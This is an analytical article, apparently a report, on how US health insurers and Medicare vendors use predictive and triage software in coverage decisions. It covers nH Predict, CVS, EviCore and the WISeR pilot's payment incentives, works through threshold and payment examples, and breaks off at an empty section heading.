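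UnitedHealth said it was "false" that naviHealth uses the tool to deny care or gives employees incentives to do so. Its spokesperson said the 1% target was one of several measures, drew on company-wide data and did not apply to any individual patient's care. Chance differences between patients would average out in data covering hundreds of thousands of stays. The spokesperson also said that supervisors responded to a missed target by looking for the reasons. This is hard to reconcile with the former employees' accounts, but most of them spoke anonymously and Lynch had lost her job.

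Several former employees thought the program was useful and blamed the way managers applied it. In 2021, some had complained internally that naviHealth's doctors were ending coverage for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor replied that one doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager later told the reporters that the company had not known of these complaints, but supervisors had heard them, and naviHealth tightened the target afterwards. If the reporting is accurate, this looks more like an operator getting what it asked for than software exploiting a loophole against its operator's wishes.

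### UnitedHealth's account

In its fullest statement of its position, a court filing of February 4, 2026, UnitedHealth describes nH Predict as a "care support tool" that helps staff and families plan for a patient's discharge. If the program predicts that a patient will leave in two weeks, for example, the coordinator can start arranging home care and safety equipment. The company employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors, who are licensed physicians. Only the medical directors may deny care as medically unnecessary. According to UnitedHealth Group, these directors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient individually and do not rely on the program.

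The filing also states that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review whether a patient still needs care, although they make the final choice of date. The company and its critics largely agree on this. The timing matters because a patient can lose coverage only at a review. At a May 2023 hearing of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, Huberty said she had seen the program applied only at admission, but that reviews then followed about every three days, even after a patient won an appeal. If each review had a 10% chance of wrongly ending coverage, a patient who still needed care through eight reviews would have a 57% chance of losing it at some point.

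Gary Bent, a retired physics professor insured by UnitedHealthcare, went through several such rounds in July 2022 while recovering from brain surgery. His wife Gloria successfully appealed two denials but lost her appeal of the third, which came a few days after her second success. He arrived home with a fever, and the next day an ambulance took him to hospital, where he spent three weeks with bacterial meningitis. Nobody has established whether a longer stay would have prevented this. NaviHealth declined to comment, saying it needed a privacy waiver from his wife.

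UnitedHealth's account and the former employees' account could both be partly true. A doctor may sign every denial while the forecast and the target influence which patients' cases the doctor reviews and when. The company's broader statement that its doctors do not rely on the program is hard to reconcile with the medical director's note in Frances Walter's file. But that note dates from 2019, and the filing mostly describes current practice.

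### The rise in skilled nursing denials

The Senate subcommittee obtained figures showing how often UnitedHealthcare initially denied requests to admit Medicare Advantage members to three kinds of facility.

| Year | Skilled nursing facilities | Rehabilitation hospitals | Long-term acute care hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 1.4% | 43.6% | 53.7% |
| 2020 | 4.1% | 41.8% | 50.9% |
| 2021 | 7.3% | 55.4% | 69.2% |
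| 2022 | 12.6% | 71.4% | 83.7% |

The denial rate for skilled nursing facilities rose ninefold. Requests also increased, so denials rose from about 3,000 to about 34,000 a year. The subcommittee noted that 2022 was the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests for UnitedHealthcare. It found no sign that Medicare Advantage members needed less of this care than before, so healthier patients probably do not explain the rise.

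The timing does not prove that nH Predict caused it. These are refusals to admit patients, while a predicted length of stay mainly affects how long the insurer keeps paying after admission. The program may have played some part in admissions, however. Notes in a January 2022 presentation describe a coordinator completing nH Predict "to determine optimal [post-acute care] placement" for a patient still in hospital. UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the notes were mistaken if they implied that the program decided admissions. The company said in its 2026 filing that coordinators have not used the program in any part of prior authorization since May 2023, which suggests they used it before then.

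Denials also rose at rehabilitation hospitals and long-term acute care hospitals, where UnitedHealth says naviHealth does not use nH Predict. Denial rates there rose by more than twice as many percentage points as at skilled nursing facilities, though they started far higher. Humana's denial rate is further evidence against blaming the program alone. Humana had contracted with naviHealth since 2017, yet its denial rate for skilled nursing facilities fell from 7.1% in 2019 to 6.3% in 2022. CVS denied 19.7% of requests for skilled nursing facility care in 2022, a higher rate than UnitedHealthcare's even after UnitedHealthcare's had risen ninefold.

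The dates are also unclear. UnitedHealth says naviHealth began some of this work for it in July 2019, while the subcommittee found a March 2021 plan to move post-acute care to naviHealth, by which time the denial rate had already almost tripled between 2019 and 2020. UnitedHealthcare was also testing a model for automatic authorization in 2021. Stricter review in general under new management would explain the pattern across all three kinds of facility better than the forecasts would, but the figures are not enough to distinguish the two explanations. Counts of how often naviHealth ended stays already under way, and how close to the forecast date, would test the forecasts' effect more directly.

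### *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Such counts may come out of the lawsuit. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter (2026) in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*. His estate and another family sued in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the company used nH Predict in place of doctors. They asked to represent other members as a class, which could include thousands of people in 21 states, according to Payerchin (2023) in *UnitedHealthcare used AI to deny patients’ health insurance coverage, lawsuit says*.

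The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from the complaint, where it is the plaintiffs' estimate of the share of appealed denials that were reversed. They also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. On those numbers, 1,000 denials would lead to two appeals and roughly two reversals, and the other 998 denials would go unreviewed. Patients who appeal are unlikely to be typical of everyone the insurer refuses, so the figure does not show what share of all denials were wrong. It does not measure the program's accuracy either, because the error in a forecast of length of stay would be a number of days. *Your Denial Doesn’t Have to Be Correct* (Zachary, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs separately put the reversal rate for prior authorization denials at more than 80%.

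On February 13, 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He allowed two to proceed, one for breach of UnitedHealth's contract with members and one for breach of the duty of good faith implied in every contract. UnitedHealth had promised in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions about care. In June 2025 the judge confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of those documents.

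This makes the case narrower than its publicity suggests. The court will not decide whether each patient was medically entitled to more days. A doctor who wrongly ended a patient's care without using nH Predict would not break the promise about who decides, but a decision made by the program could break it even if the patient no longer qualified for care. A win for either side would therefore reveal little about how many denials were wrong.

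UnitedHealth wanted to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether the program had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused. Her March 9 *Order* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) requires the company to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve and whether they designed it to take the place of doctors' decisions. UnitedHealth must also produce its projections of savings from buying naviHealth, its AI Review Board's records on the program, and documents on the evaluation, pay and discipline of coordinators and medical directors. Some of the material goes back to January 2017, which will allow a comparison of practices before and after the company adopted the program.

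The order does not require the company to produce the program's source code, rules or underlying data, so the plaintiffs will struggle to test the forecasts. The records on pay and discipline may be more useful to them, because the strongest accusation concerns what naviHealth told its staff to do with a forecast. The order also leaves out rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals, since the plaintiffs offered no evidence against the company's statement that it does not use nH Predict there.

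The law firm ArentFox Schiff, in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, took the order as a sign that suits over AI-based denials are gaining traction. But Judge Elkins did not rule on the facts, and she expressly left for later whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

The case has moved slowly since then. The court moved the deadline for the documents from March 30 to April 29, as Hilton reported in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial documents*, and granted another short extension in May. Later that month, it reset the schedule for expert evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action. UnitedHealth then tried to add a "filed-rate" defense, which stops courts from awarding damages that would in effect change a price set under a regulator's authority. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law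 in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), filed on August 17, the plaintiffs replied that the deadline for new defenses had passed more than a year earlier. UnitedHealth said it had not understood the plaintiffs' theory of damages well enough to raise the defense sooner.

Humana faces a separate class action over its use of nH Predict, based on what Potter calls nearly identical facts. There is less public evidence against Humana. The Senate subcommittee could not determine how much the company used automation or predictive software to deny requests, and the 1% target comes from naviHealth's documents, not Humana's. But naviHealth managed care for both insurers, so the records that UnitedHealth must now produce about coordinators' targets and training could matter in both cases.

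## Models that choose which requests to approve and which to examine

NaviHealth mainly used nH Predict on patients already receiving nursing care. Insurers also use software earlier, to sort prior authorization requests as they arrive. Insurers often defend these programs, called triage models, by pointing out that they usually cannot deny a request. But the insurer chooses how confident the model must be before it approves a request, and that affects how many patients have to wait for a reviewer who may refuse them.

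### How a threshold puts a price on errors

A triage model gives each request a score, usually an estimate of how likely the request is to deserve approval. The software approves requests that score above a threshold the insurer sets, often within minutes, and passes the rest to reviewers, who may approve or deny them. The right threshold depends on the model's accuracy, but also on how much harm each kind of error does and who suffers it.

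Suppose p is the probability that a request meets the coverage rules. Approving it automatically has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, where A is the cost of a wrong approval. Sending it to review costs R in staff time and may lead to a wrong denial. If reviewers refuse a fraction d of the requests they ought to approve, and each wrong denial costs D, then review has an expected cost of R + p × d × D. (This assumes that reviewers catch every request that breaks the rules.) Automatic approval is cheaper when

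p > (A − R) / (A + d × D).

The right-hand side is the threshold, which rises with the cost of a wrong approval and falls with the cost of a wrong denial. An insurer's threshold implies a figure for the cost of a wrong denial, even if the insurer never discusses it.

Suppose a model correctly estimates the chance that each of 1,000 requests meets the rules: 98% for 600 requests, 90% for 200, 80% for 100 and 50% for the other 100. A wrong approval costs $1,000, a review costs $25, and reviewers wrongly refuse one in ten of the valid requests they see. The table shows the results when the insurer changes only the dollar cost it assigns to a wrong denial.

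| Price of a wrong denial | Threshold | Requests sent to review | Wrong approvals | Wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | 75% | 100 | 52 | 5 |
| $250 | 95% | 400 | 12 | 31 |

The model is equally accurate in both rows. With the lower price, the insurer reviews four times as many requests and wrongly denies six times as many. It avoids 40 wrong approvals, worth $40,000, and spends $7,500 more on reviewers, for a net gain of $32,500. The higher threshold is worthwhile only if each of the 26 additional wrong denials costs less than $1,250. That may well be true for the insurer, whose costs come mainly from appeals, complaints and the occasional penalty, but it is much less likely to be true for the patients.

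An insurer may set a high threshold for automatic approval in good faith, since a wrong approval can hurt the patient as well as the insurer. If reviewers never refused a valid request, a higher threshold would cause delay but no wrong denials.

### CVS's two settings

The clearest record of an insurer choosing a threshold concerns CVS Health, which owns the insurer Aetna, and appears in a report by the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. CVS trained a model on requests from 2017 and most of 2018 to predict the probability that a request for an inpatient stay would be approved. Staff then tested the model on requests from the next seven months at two settings, one to "Maximize savings" and one to "Maximize auto-approvals". The report's summary describes the second setting as a model built to "Maximize Approvals" that put profits at risk by approving too many requests.

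Both settings compared the staff time saved by an automatic approval with "medical cost loss", CVS's term for the price of care that the model approved but CVS would have refused. To maximize savings, the model approved only cases in which the staff savings were always greater than the expected loss. To maximize approvals, it kept approving cases until the two were equal. As the subcommittee describes them, neither calculation included a cost for wrongly refusing care, so D is zero in the formula above.

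For Medicare Advantage members, the savings setting produced a net gain of about $3.6 million, and the approvals setting produced a net loss of more than $400,000. CVS labeled an approval a "Mistake" if its staff thought the company should have denied the request. The mistake rate was 1.5% at the savings setting and 2.1% at the approvals setting. Across nearly half a million requests, the higher rate added more than $8 million in medical costs, about half of which would have been offset by savings in staff time.

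Under this definition, a mistake is a disagreement with CVS's own reviewers, which is a proxy for a disagreement with Medicare's rules. If the model had approved a request that a reviewer wrongly denied, CVS would presumably have counted the model's correct decision as a mistake. The test would also have rewarded the model for repeating any errors in the past decisions it learned from.

The "Mistake" rate was 0.5% for admissions to ordinary hospitals but 5.2% for post-acute care. A later presentation proposed that CVS automatically approve 12.2% of Medicare Advantage admissions overall but only 2.0% of those for post-acute care. The formula gives a similar result when a service is expensive and wrong denials carry no penalty. If a nursing stay costs $16,000 and a review costs $25, automatic approval saves money only when the model is more than 99.8% sure. Patients who need expensive care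 are therefore the most likely to wait for a reviewer, even when their cases are fairly clear.

CVS said it did not use these models to decide facility admissions between 2019 and 2022. It began using the admissions model in May 2023, and only for skilled nursing facilities. The tests therefore do not show that the model caused any particular patient to lose care, but they are better evidence of what CVS wanted from it. CVS told the subcommittee that it had "focused" on the savings approach but "continued to strive" to approve more cases automatically. Its staff compared the two settings and the company preferred the more profitable one, so this looks more like an operator choosing among outcomes than software defeating its operator's purpose.

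### What CVS saved by denying requests

CVS had a financial reason to keep reviewing requests. According to a May 2019 presentation, the company avoided more than $660 million in inpatient costs for Medicare Advantage members in 2018, and other documents attribute most such savings to denied admissions. In October 2022, CVS estimated that 225,000 denials of inpatient admissions across all its types of insurance had saved $2.5 billion. Automatically approving as many as 174,000 such requests would save at most $13.3 million in staff costs. By these estimates, an average denial saved about $11,000, roughly 145 times the $76 or so that an automatic approval would save.

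The totals do not show how many denials were wrong, because an insurer that refused only unnecessary stays would also report large savings. Some of the refused patients probably received cheaper care elsewhere.

Automation also let CVS concentrate its reviewers on requests it was likely to refuse. A March 2019 strategy presentation described Project Moses, which would approve some requests automatically so that staff could "focus on codes that have a 'significant' probability to be denied". CVS said it did not start the project until August 2020 and then applied it to a limited number of procedures. In January 2019, the company expected procedure requests in its Medicare division to grow by 16% that year while the team reviewing them shrank from 242 people to 220. Without more automation, each reviewer would have had about 28% more requests.

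Concentrating reviewers this way makes sense if the aim is to catch unnecessary care, since there is little point in having a doctor read requests that the insurer always approves. The insurer could also stop requiring permission for those services. CVS considered a plan to reduce its overall volume of prior authorizations but "de-prioritized" it because the effect on savings was "too large to move forward", according to the agenda for a March 2022 meeting on automation. The same agenda listed a "significant opportunity" to increase automatic approvals, which would let CVS approve more requests by software while keeping the ability to refuse others.

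CVS reviewed 57.5% more post-acute requests in 2022 than in 2019, while its Medicare Advantage enrollment grew by about 40%. Its denial rate for this care stayed fairly stable, so the rate alone doesn't show the additional denials that came from reviewing more requests. By the end of 2022, CVS automatically approved 76% of Medicare Advantage requests for procedures but only 11% of those concerning admission to a facility or length of stay.

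Post-Acute Analytics, another CVS program, used a vendor's AI to monitor patients in skilled nursing facilities through their electronic records, not to triage requests. CVS listed lower medical spending as the program's main benefit. In April 2021, a vice president emailed colleagues that she had about a week to find $19.5 million in Medicare savings for the following year. Post-Acute Analytics accounted for the largest share of the savings her team proposed.

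CVS at first expected the program to save about $4 million a year. By November 2021, it projected that an expanded version would save $77.3 million over three years. Part of the increase presumably came from expanding to more states. The program began in Ohio and Kentucky and had approval in 16 states by late 2022. Both savings figures are forecasts, and the subcommittee does not report what the program saved. CVS ended the program in 2023.

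A CVS spokesperson quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims* said the inquiry "significantly misrepresents" the company's use of prior authorization. The spokesperson said many of the documents were outdated and others were drafts or internal discussions that did not reflect final decisions. CVS had recently received a perfect score in a federal audit of its compliance with the 2024 coverage rules. The objection about drafts is a fair reason not to treat every presentation as policy, but a 2024 audit is weak evidence of how the company weighed savings in 2019. CVS has maintained that its software could not issue final denials. The staff who issued them could see the software's recommendations, although CVS said it had not directed them to look.

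### UnitedHealthcare's automatic authorization model

UnitedHealthcare considered a similar program in early 2021. Its "Auto Authorization Model" approved some requests for medical procedures automatically and "force pended" others, setting them aside for a review team. The model weighed how often the company currently denied the service, how prone the service was to fraud and waste, and how much an automatic approval would save in staff costs.

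Using the current denial rate to choose which requests to examine is reasonable if frequent denials mean that doctors often request the service unnecessarily. But the rate would also be high if reviewers were too strict. The model would then send more requests to those same reviewers, and their denials would help keep the rate high.

An internal committee learned in April 2021 that early tests had produced "faster handle times" and more denials. According to the minutes, staff had "validated" the increase "based on finding contraindicated evidence missed in the original review". By the company's account, then, the additional denials corrected reviews that had overlooked reasons against treatment. The subcommittee emphasized that the company knew the technology increased denials and reduced the time per case, while it also wanted to spend less on reviewers.

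The subcommittee acknowledged in a footnote that nothing in the minutes suggests the model took the decision to deny requests away from clinicians. Clinicians who used the model denied requests more often, which could be because they saw better evidence or because they treated force-pended requests as suspect. A full test would have checked whether earlier reviewers had also missed evidence in favor of treatment. The subcommittee describes no such check and doesn't say how large the increase in denials was.

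At its May meeting, the committee worried about the cost of "increasing manual review rates" in the Medicare Advantage division. It tentatively approved the model and agreed to consider later whether to send more kinds of request to reviewers. Staff costs were evidently one of the main limits on the number of reviews.

The link between this model and the rise in UnitedHealthcare's denials of post-acute care is weak. The model sorted requests for medical procedures, and the company's denial rate for all services barely changed, from 7.3% in 2019 to 7.6% in 2022. If a general triage model had caused the rise, denials of other services would probably have increased too. UnitedHealthcare told Fierce Healthcare that the inquiry mischaracterized its clinical practices and ignored federal criteria that require greater scrutiny of post-acute care.

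### EviCore's "dial"

CVS tested two thresholds, but former employees of EviCore say EviCore moved its threshold whenever it wanted a different number of denials. A 2024 investigation by ProPublica and the Capitol Forum found that some insiders called the company's triage program "the dial". EviCore, which the insurer Cigna owns, reviews requests for scans, cancer treatment, heart procedures and other specialized care for other insurers, whose plans cover about 100 million people.

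The program scores each request on its chance of approval. It cannot deny a request, and only a doctor can issue a final denial. According to five former employees, EviCore could increase denials by sending every request that scored below 95% to its reviewers, or reduce them by sending only those below 75%. "That's the game we would play," said a former executive involved in the technology. In the worked example above, raising the threshold from 75% to 95% increases total denials, right and wrong, from 55 to 121.

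EviCore's contracts gave it reasons to adjust the threshold. It told insurers that every dollar they spent on its services would save them three, and its salespeople boasted of a 15% increase in denials. Under some contracts, EviCore takes responsibility for paying for a type of care. If an insurer normally spends $10 million a year on MRI scans, EviCore keeps all or part of any savings below that amount. A former employee said that Aetna and Cigna had asked for "high touch" plans, which sent more requests to reviewers. Others said that when EviCore had not saved enough to justify its contracts, it sometimes changed the threshold without telling its clients. It also lowered the threshold when doctors or employers complained about denials.

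Cigna replied on EviCore's behalf that the company uses algorithms "ONLY to accelerate approval of appropriate care" and reduce paperwork. It said EviCore based its decisions on medical guidelines and kept its reviewers separate from the teams that developed the algorithm and dealt with clients. Aetna said it never automates denials for lack of medical necessity, but did not directly answer the question about high-touch plans.

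None of this contradicts the former employees' accounts, because even a reviewer who follows the guidelines and never speaks to the sales team sees only the requests selected by the threshold. Most of ProPublica's sources were anonymous, and their accounts do not show how often EviCore moved the threshold or how many valid requests its reviewers then refused. But they describe EviCore changing the threshold to reach a savings goal, which would make the additional denials a deliberate choice by the operator. Dave Jones, a former California insurance commissioner, said that changing the number of reviews did not appear to break any rule. He was more troubled by paying a company according to how much care it refuses.

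Review can also reduce care without a denial. When EviCore reviewed scans for Vermont's Medicaid program, which insures people on low incomes, requests for heart imaging fell by 38% in a little over a year, and those for other imaging fell by 16%. EviCore calls this the "sentinel effect" and attributes it to doctors ordering fewer inappropriate tests. Doctors told ProPublica that colleagues give up on legitimate requests because fighting EviCore is so difficult. Both may happen, but a denial rate doesn't measure either effect because it counts only the requests that doctors still make.

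John Cupp, a 61-year-old welder from Ohio, had swollen ankles and shortness of breath when EviCore twice refused to approve a heart catheter examination in late 2021. His doctor requested a cheaper stress test instead, which EviCore approved. Cupp died of cardiac arrest the day after the test. Three of the four heart specialists whom ProPublica consulted thought the catheter examination had been appropriate, and the other would have chosen the stress test. It isn't known whether EviCore's threshold at the time affected his case. But sending more requests to review can raise denials even if everyone follows the guidelines, because many cases leave room for judgment, as the specialists' disagreement shows.

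### The 2025 pledges

In June 2025, CMS (2025) announced that insurers whose plans cover nearly eight in ten Americans had pledged to reform prior authorization. They promised to require approval for fewer services, answer more requests immediately, and have medical professionals review every request they refused on clinical grounds. AHIP (2025), the insurers' trade association, called the last promise "a standard already in place".

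Insurers have presented their pledge to have clinicians review denials as a limit on AI. AHIP and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Prior Authorization Industry Initiative* (2026), a presentation to state regulators, puts the pledge under the heading "AI Limited to Approvals". The pledge itself only requires a qualified clinician to review denials based on medical necessity, and does not mention AI. An earlier AHIP slide, quoted in Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards* (2025), ruled out using AI for such denials "without a clinician review". Both versions would let software recommend a denial for a clinician to confirm, and neither limits how an insurer sets the threshold for sending a request to that clinician. The National Health Law Program, a patients' rights group, said the pledges "largely repeat existing obligations".

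Before the pledge, some insurers had reported plans to use AI for more than approvals. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) reports the results of state regulators' survey of 93 health insurers. Among the 76 that sold major medical plans to individuals, 52 reported AI for approving prior authorization requests and nine reported it for denying them. These figures include companies that were only exploring the idea, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). Of the AI models for prior authorization, 29% were in actual use, the lowest share among the ten areas in the survey. The survey did not cover Medicare Advantage, and it counted fairly simple statistical models as AI. Fifteen of the 84 companies that answered questions about testing did not document how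 accurate their models' results were.

The most measurable promise is that by 2027 insurers will give at least 80% of approvals in real time when doctors file complete requests electronically. The share was about 20% in August 2025, according to Word & Brown. The target gives insurers some reason to keep thresholds lower. In the worked example, the software issues 95% of all approvals when the threshold is 75%, but only 68% when it is 95%, so an insurer with the higher threshold would probably miss the target.

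But the target covers only approvals, as the interviewer's introduction to Thornton (2026), *AHIP's Jeanette Thornton on Prior Authorization Reform, Midterms*, points out. Denials do not count against it. Suppose an insurer approves 900 requests, 700 of them (78%) in real time, which is just short of the 80% goal. If it denied 25 of the 200 slower cases instead of approving them, it would meet the goal. There is no evidence that insurers plan to do this, but the possibility makes the target a hackable proxy for easier access to care. The target also leaves out requests that doctors send by phone, mail or fax, which made up 45% of requests for medical services in 2025.

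Insurers say they have eliminated 6.5 million prior authorizations, or 11%, since the pledge. AHIP has not identified which services these were, according to KFF Health News' *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (2026), and the public dashboards the government suggested it would create did not exist a year later. Health Exec's *Insurance industry boasts 11% reduction in prior authorizations since 2025 reform rollout* noted that insurers' April 2026 progress update gave no current figure for real-time approvals. *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (Heath, 2026) reported in November that most insurers were still struggling to connect their computer systems in time for the January 1, 2027 federal deadline.

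### Whether automating only approvals is enough

Insurers approve most requests, and a patient whose case is clear gains nothing by waiting for a reviewer. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that such cases suit automation well, and that automating them could free reviewers to spend longer on difficult ones. Thornton defends keeping some review, saying that as much as a quarter of American health care is wasteful or harmful.

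Software that can only approve requests cannot refuse care on its own, but the insurer can still choose which requests reach a reviewer. Limiting software to approvals also does not correct errors in the past decisions it learns from. Mello and colleagues warn that a model trained on an insurer's earlier denials may treat wrongful ones as correct. They also worry that AI summaries could bias reviewers before they read the file.

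Cheaper reviews could lead to more wrong denials. In the worked example, if the insurer puts no price on a wrong denial, its threshold is 97.5% and 600 patients still receive immediate approval, because reviewing their requests would cost more than it saved. If software cut the cost of a review from $25 to $10, the threshold would rise to 99%. The insurer would then review all 1,000 requests, and wrong denials would rise from 31 to about 90. Better software could prevent this by making reviewers more accurate. If they wrongly refused only 3% of valid requests instead of 10%, there would be about 27 wrong denials. Tahir and Norman report in *As AI Makes More Health Coverage Decisions, the Risks to Patients Grow* that executives at nearly every major insurer told Wall Street analysts in 2026 that using AI in coverage decisions would save money. The savings could come from lower staff costs,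 fewer approvals or both.

Mello and colleagues propose that insurers attest that they use AI only for straightforward approvals, and that clinicians judge complex requests without an AI summary that recommends denial. This would protect the reviewer's independence better than the 2025 pledge does. But an insurer could truthfully sign such a statement and then raise its approval threshold from 75% to 95%. To detect the change, a regulator would need to know what share of requests for each service went to review and how many of those the insurer denied. Insurers' new public reports combine all services and don't have to give reasons for denials, according to a KFF analysis cited in Becker's Hospital Review's *Insurers have cut prior auth requirements by 11%*.

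## Paying reviewers a share of what they refuse: Medicare's WISeR pilot

The WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) pilot brings prior authorization to traditional Medicare for treatments that CMS considers prone to fraud or overuse. CMS hires technology companies to review the requests and pays them a share of the spending they avert by refusing. CMS has published these payment terms, which are the equivalent of a reward function in reinforcement learning. By contrast, CVS's savings from refusing requests became public only because a Senate subcommittee obtained its documents, and former employees revealed how EviCore used its "dial".

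The pilot began in January 2026 and will run until December 31, 2031, unless CMS or Congress ends it sooner. It covers six states, each with its own vendor. Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* lists the vendors as Cohere Health in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona. The 13 kinds of service under review include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators, surgery for spinal fractures and skin substitutes. About 207,500 people in these states received at least one of the services through traditional Medicare in 2024, according to KFF.

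Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor can ask for approval before treating a patient. The vendor should normally answer within three days, or two if waiting could endanger the patient. Software may help with any decision, but a clinician must review a request before the vendor refuses it (a "non-affirmation"). After a refusal, the doctor may resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to discuss it with a clinician who knows the condition.

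A doctor may also treat the patient without asking first. Medicare's regular claims contractor then holds the bill while the vendor checks the patient's records, and denies it if the vendor finds that the treatment did not meet Medicare's rules. Most doctors therefore face the vendor's review whether or not they ask first.

### What a denial earns

For each denial that lasts, CMS pays the vendor

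B × (1 − d) × 25% × q.

B, the regional benchmark, is what Medicare typically spends in the area when a patient receives the service, excluding the patient's share of the bill. The discount, d, is the share of claims for the service that Medicare's contractors in that state denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. CMS subtracts it because Medicare would have saved that money without the pilot. The quality multiplier, q, depends mainly on how accurate and timely the vendor's decisions are. It is 100% for a score of 85 or more, 95% for a score from 60 to 84, and 90% for any lower score. The vendor earns nothing for an approval. CMS's guide, revised in December 2025 to reflect changes in its payment method, sets the vendor's share at 25%, though many reports put it at 10% to 20%.

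Suppose the benchmark is $10,000 and the discount is 8%. A vendor then earns $2,300 for a lasting denial with a full quality score and $2,070 with the lowest. The table shows what the vendor would earn from 1,000 requests if it refused more of them and its quality score fell to the bottom band.

| Lasting denials | Quality multiplier | Payment per denial | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | $2,300 | $460,000 |
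| 223 | 90% | $2,070 | $461,610 |
| 300 | 90% | $2,070 | $621,000 |

A vendor loses a tenth of its income if its quality score falls below 60, no matter how far below. It can make up that loss with 23 additional denials. If it refuses 100 more requests, it comes out ahead unless doctors and patients get about 78 of those denials reversed.

If the additional denials are wrong, the vendor's reward rises while patients lose care that Medicare covers. The payment rule is therefore hackable as Skalse and colleagues define the term, but this does not show whether any vendor has exploited it.

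The example leaves out what the vendor pays its reviewers and the risk of penalties. CMS may demand a corrective action plan, withhold payment or remove the vendor from the pilot. A vendor removed after a year would lose its income for the remaining years, which could easily outweigh the additional $161,000. Review costs matter more for cheap services. If the benchmark were $400, a lasting denial would earn $92 at full quality, less than the cost of four more reviews at $25 each. The incentive is strongest for expensive treatments such as nerve stimulators, for which Medicare paid an average of $17,200 in 2024. At the same discount, refusing one would earn nearly $4,000.

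The design benefits taxpayers because CMS pays little to a vendor that finds no waste, whereas a contractor that receives only its costs has no financial reason to look harder. But it also gives the vendor a reason to label necessary care as waste.

### Denials that nobody reverses

CMS cancels the payment for a denial if the doctor resubmits the request within 120 days and the vendor approves it, or if Medicare pays the claim after an appeal. If the appeal succeeds after CMS has paid the vendor, CMS takes the money back. A vendor that refuses a useless treatment should keep its payment, because a resubmission or appeal should not overturn a correct denial. But the vendor earns the same amount for a wrong denial if the doctor is too busy to resubmit the request or the patient decides to live with the pain.

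Appeals are a limited check on refusals because Medicare's appeal rights apply to denied claims, and a doctor can file a claim only after providing the treatment. To appeal a refused injection, she must first give it and risk not being paid. If the patient never receives the injection, there is no claim to appeal, and the vendor keeps its payment.

The 120-day limit also appears to let a vendor keep its payment for a denial if the doctor resubmits the request after the limit and the vendor approves it. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* allows only one payment per patient for a given service, however often the doctor resubmits. But the participant guide treats a request made after 120 days as new for payment purposes, so a second denial could earn the vendor a second payment.

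Vendors may also refuse a request that contains technical errors or lacks documents. CMS says the payment is for refusing care that fails Medicare's coverage criteria, but the guide's conditions for payment do not exclude refusals over paperwork. If the doctor gives up, the vendor could earn as much for refusing a request that lacks a scan as for refusing an unnecessary operation.

Averted spending is also a rough proxy for what Medicare saves. In KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, New Jersey physician Dorota Gribbin described a patient who needed a procedure for back pain. By the time approval arrived, the patient had gone to the hospital for more expensive care. If the vendor had refused the procedure, the formula would have credited the vendor with the procedure's average cost and left out the hospital bill.

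The formula also doesn't count treatments that doctors stop requesting. If a vendor teaches doctors which patients qualify, Medicare may save money, but the vendor can't earn anything by refusing unsuitable requests that the doctors no longer make. CMS still requires vendors to provide this teaching.

### CMS's safeguards

CMS argues that its rules discourage wrongful denials. One rule requires a clinician to confirm each denial. The vendor supplies that clinician and would profit from the denial, so the protection depends on how independently the clinician judges the request.

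CMS also promises regular audits of whether denials follow Medicare's criteria. The results count toward the quality score, which can lower a vendor's payments by at most 10%, but CMS could also respond to them by withholding payment or removing the vendor. Vendors probably fear these stronger penalties most, but how well they deter wrong denials depends on how often the audits catch them and how readily CMS acts. In June 2026, members of Congress were still asking when CMS would publish the first audit, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene (2026).

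In some cases, the limit of one payment per patient and service is a better safeguard than the quality score. A vendor that carelessly refuses a valid request must review it again at its own expense, and it earns nothing if it then approves. This rewards accuracy when the service is cheap and the doctor persists, but it does little for a patient whose doctor gives up after the first refusal.

CMS also told vendors to begin exempting providers with good records in July 2026. A provider qualifies by filing at least ten requests in an assessment period and having at least 90% of them approved. Vendors may loosen this standard but not tighten it. The vendor's own decisions determine who qualifies, so a doctor who files exactly ten requests does not qualify if the vendor refuses two.

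Whether a vendor wants to exempt a doctor depends on the price of her services. Suppose a tenth of her requests would end in lasting denials, and each review costs $25. With the $400 benchmark, the vendor earns an average of $9 per review, which is less than the review costs, so it saves money by exempting her. With the $10,000 benchmark, it earns an average of $230 per review, so exempting her loses it $205 per request. CMS's fixed rule is therefore most useful for expensive services, where vendors have the least reason to grant exemptions on their own.

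### Delays in the first months

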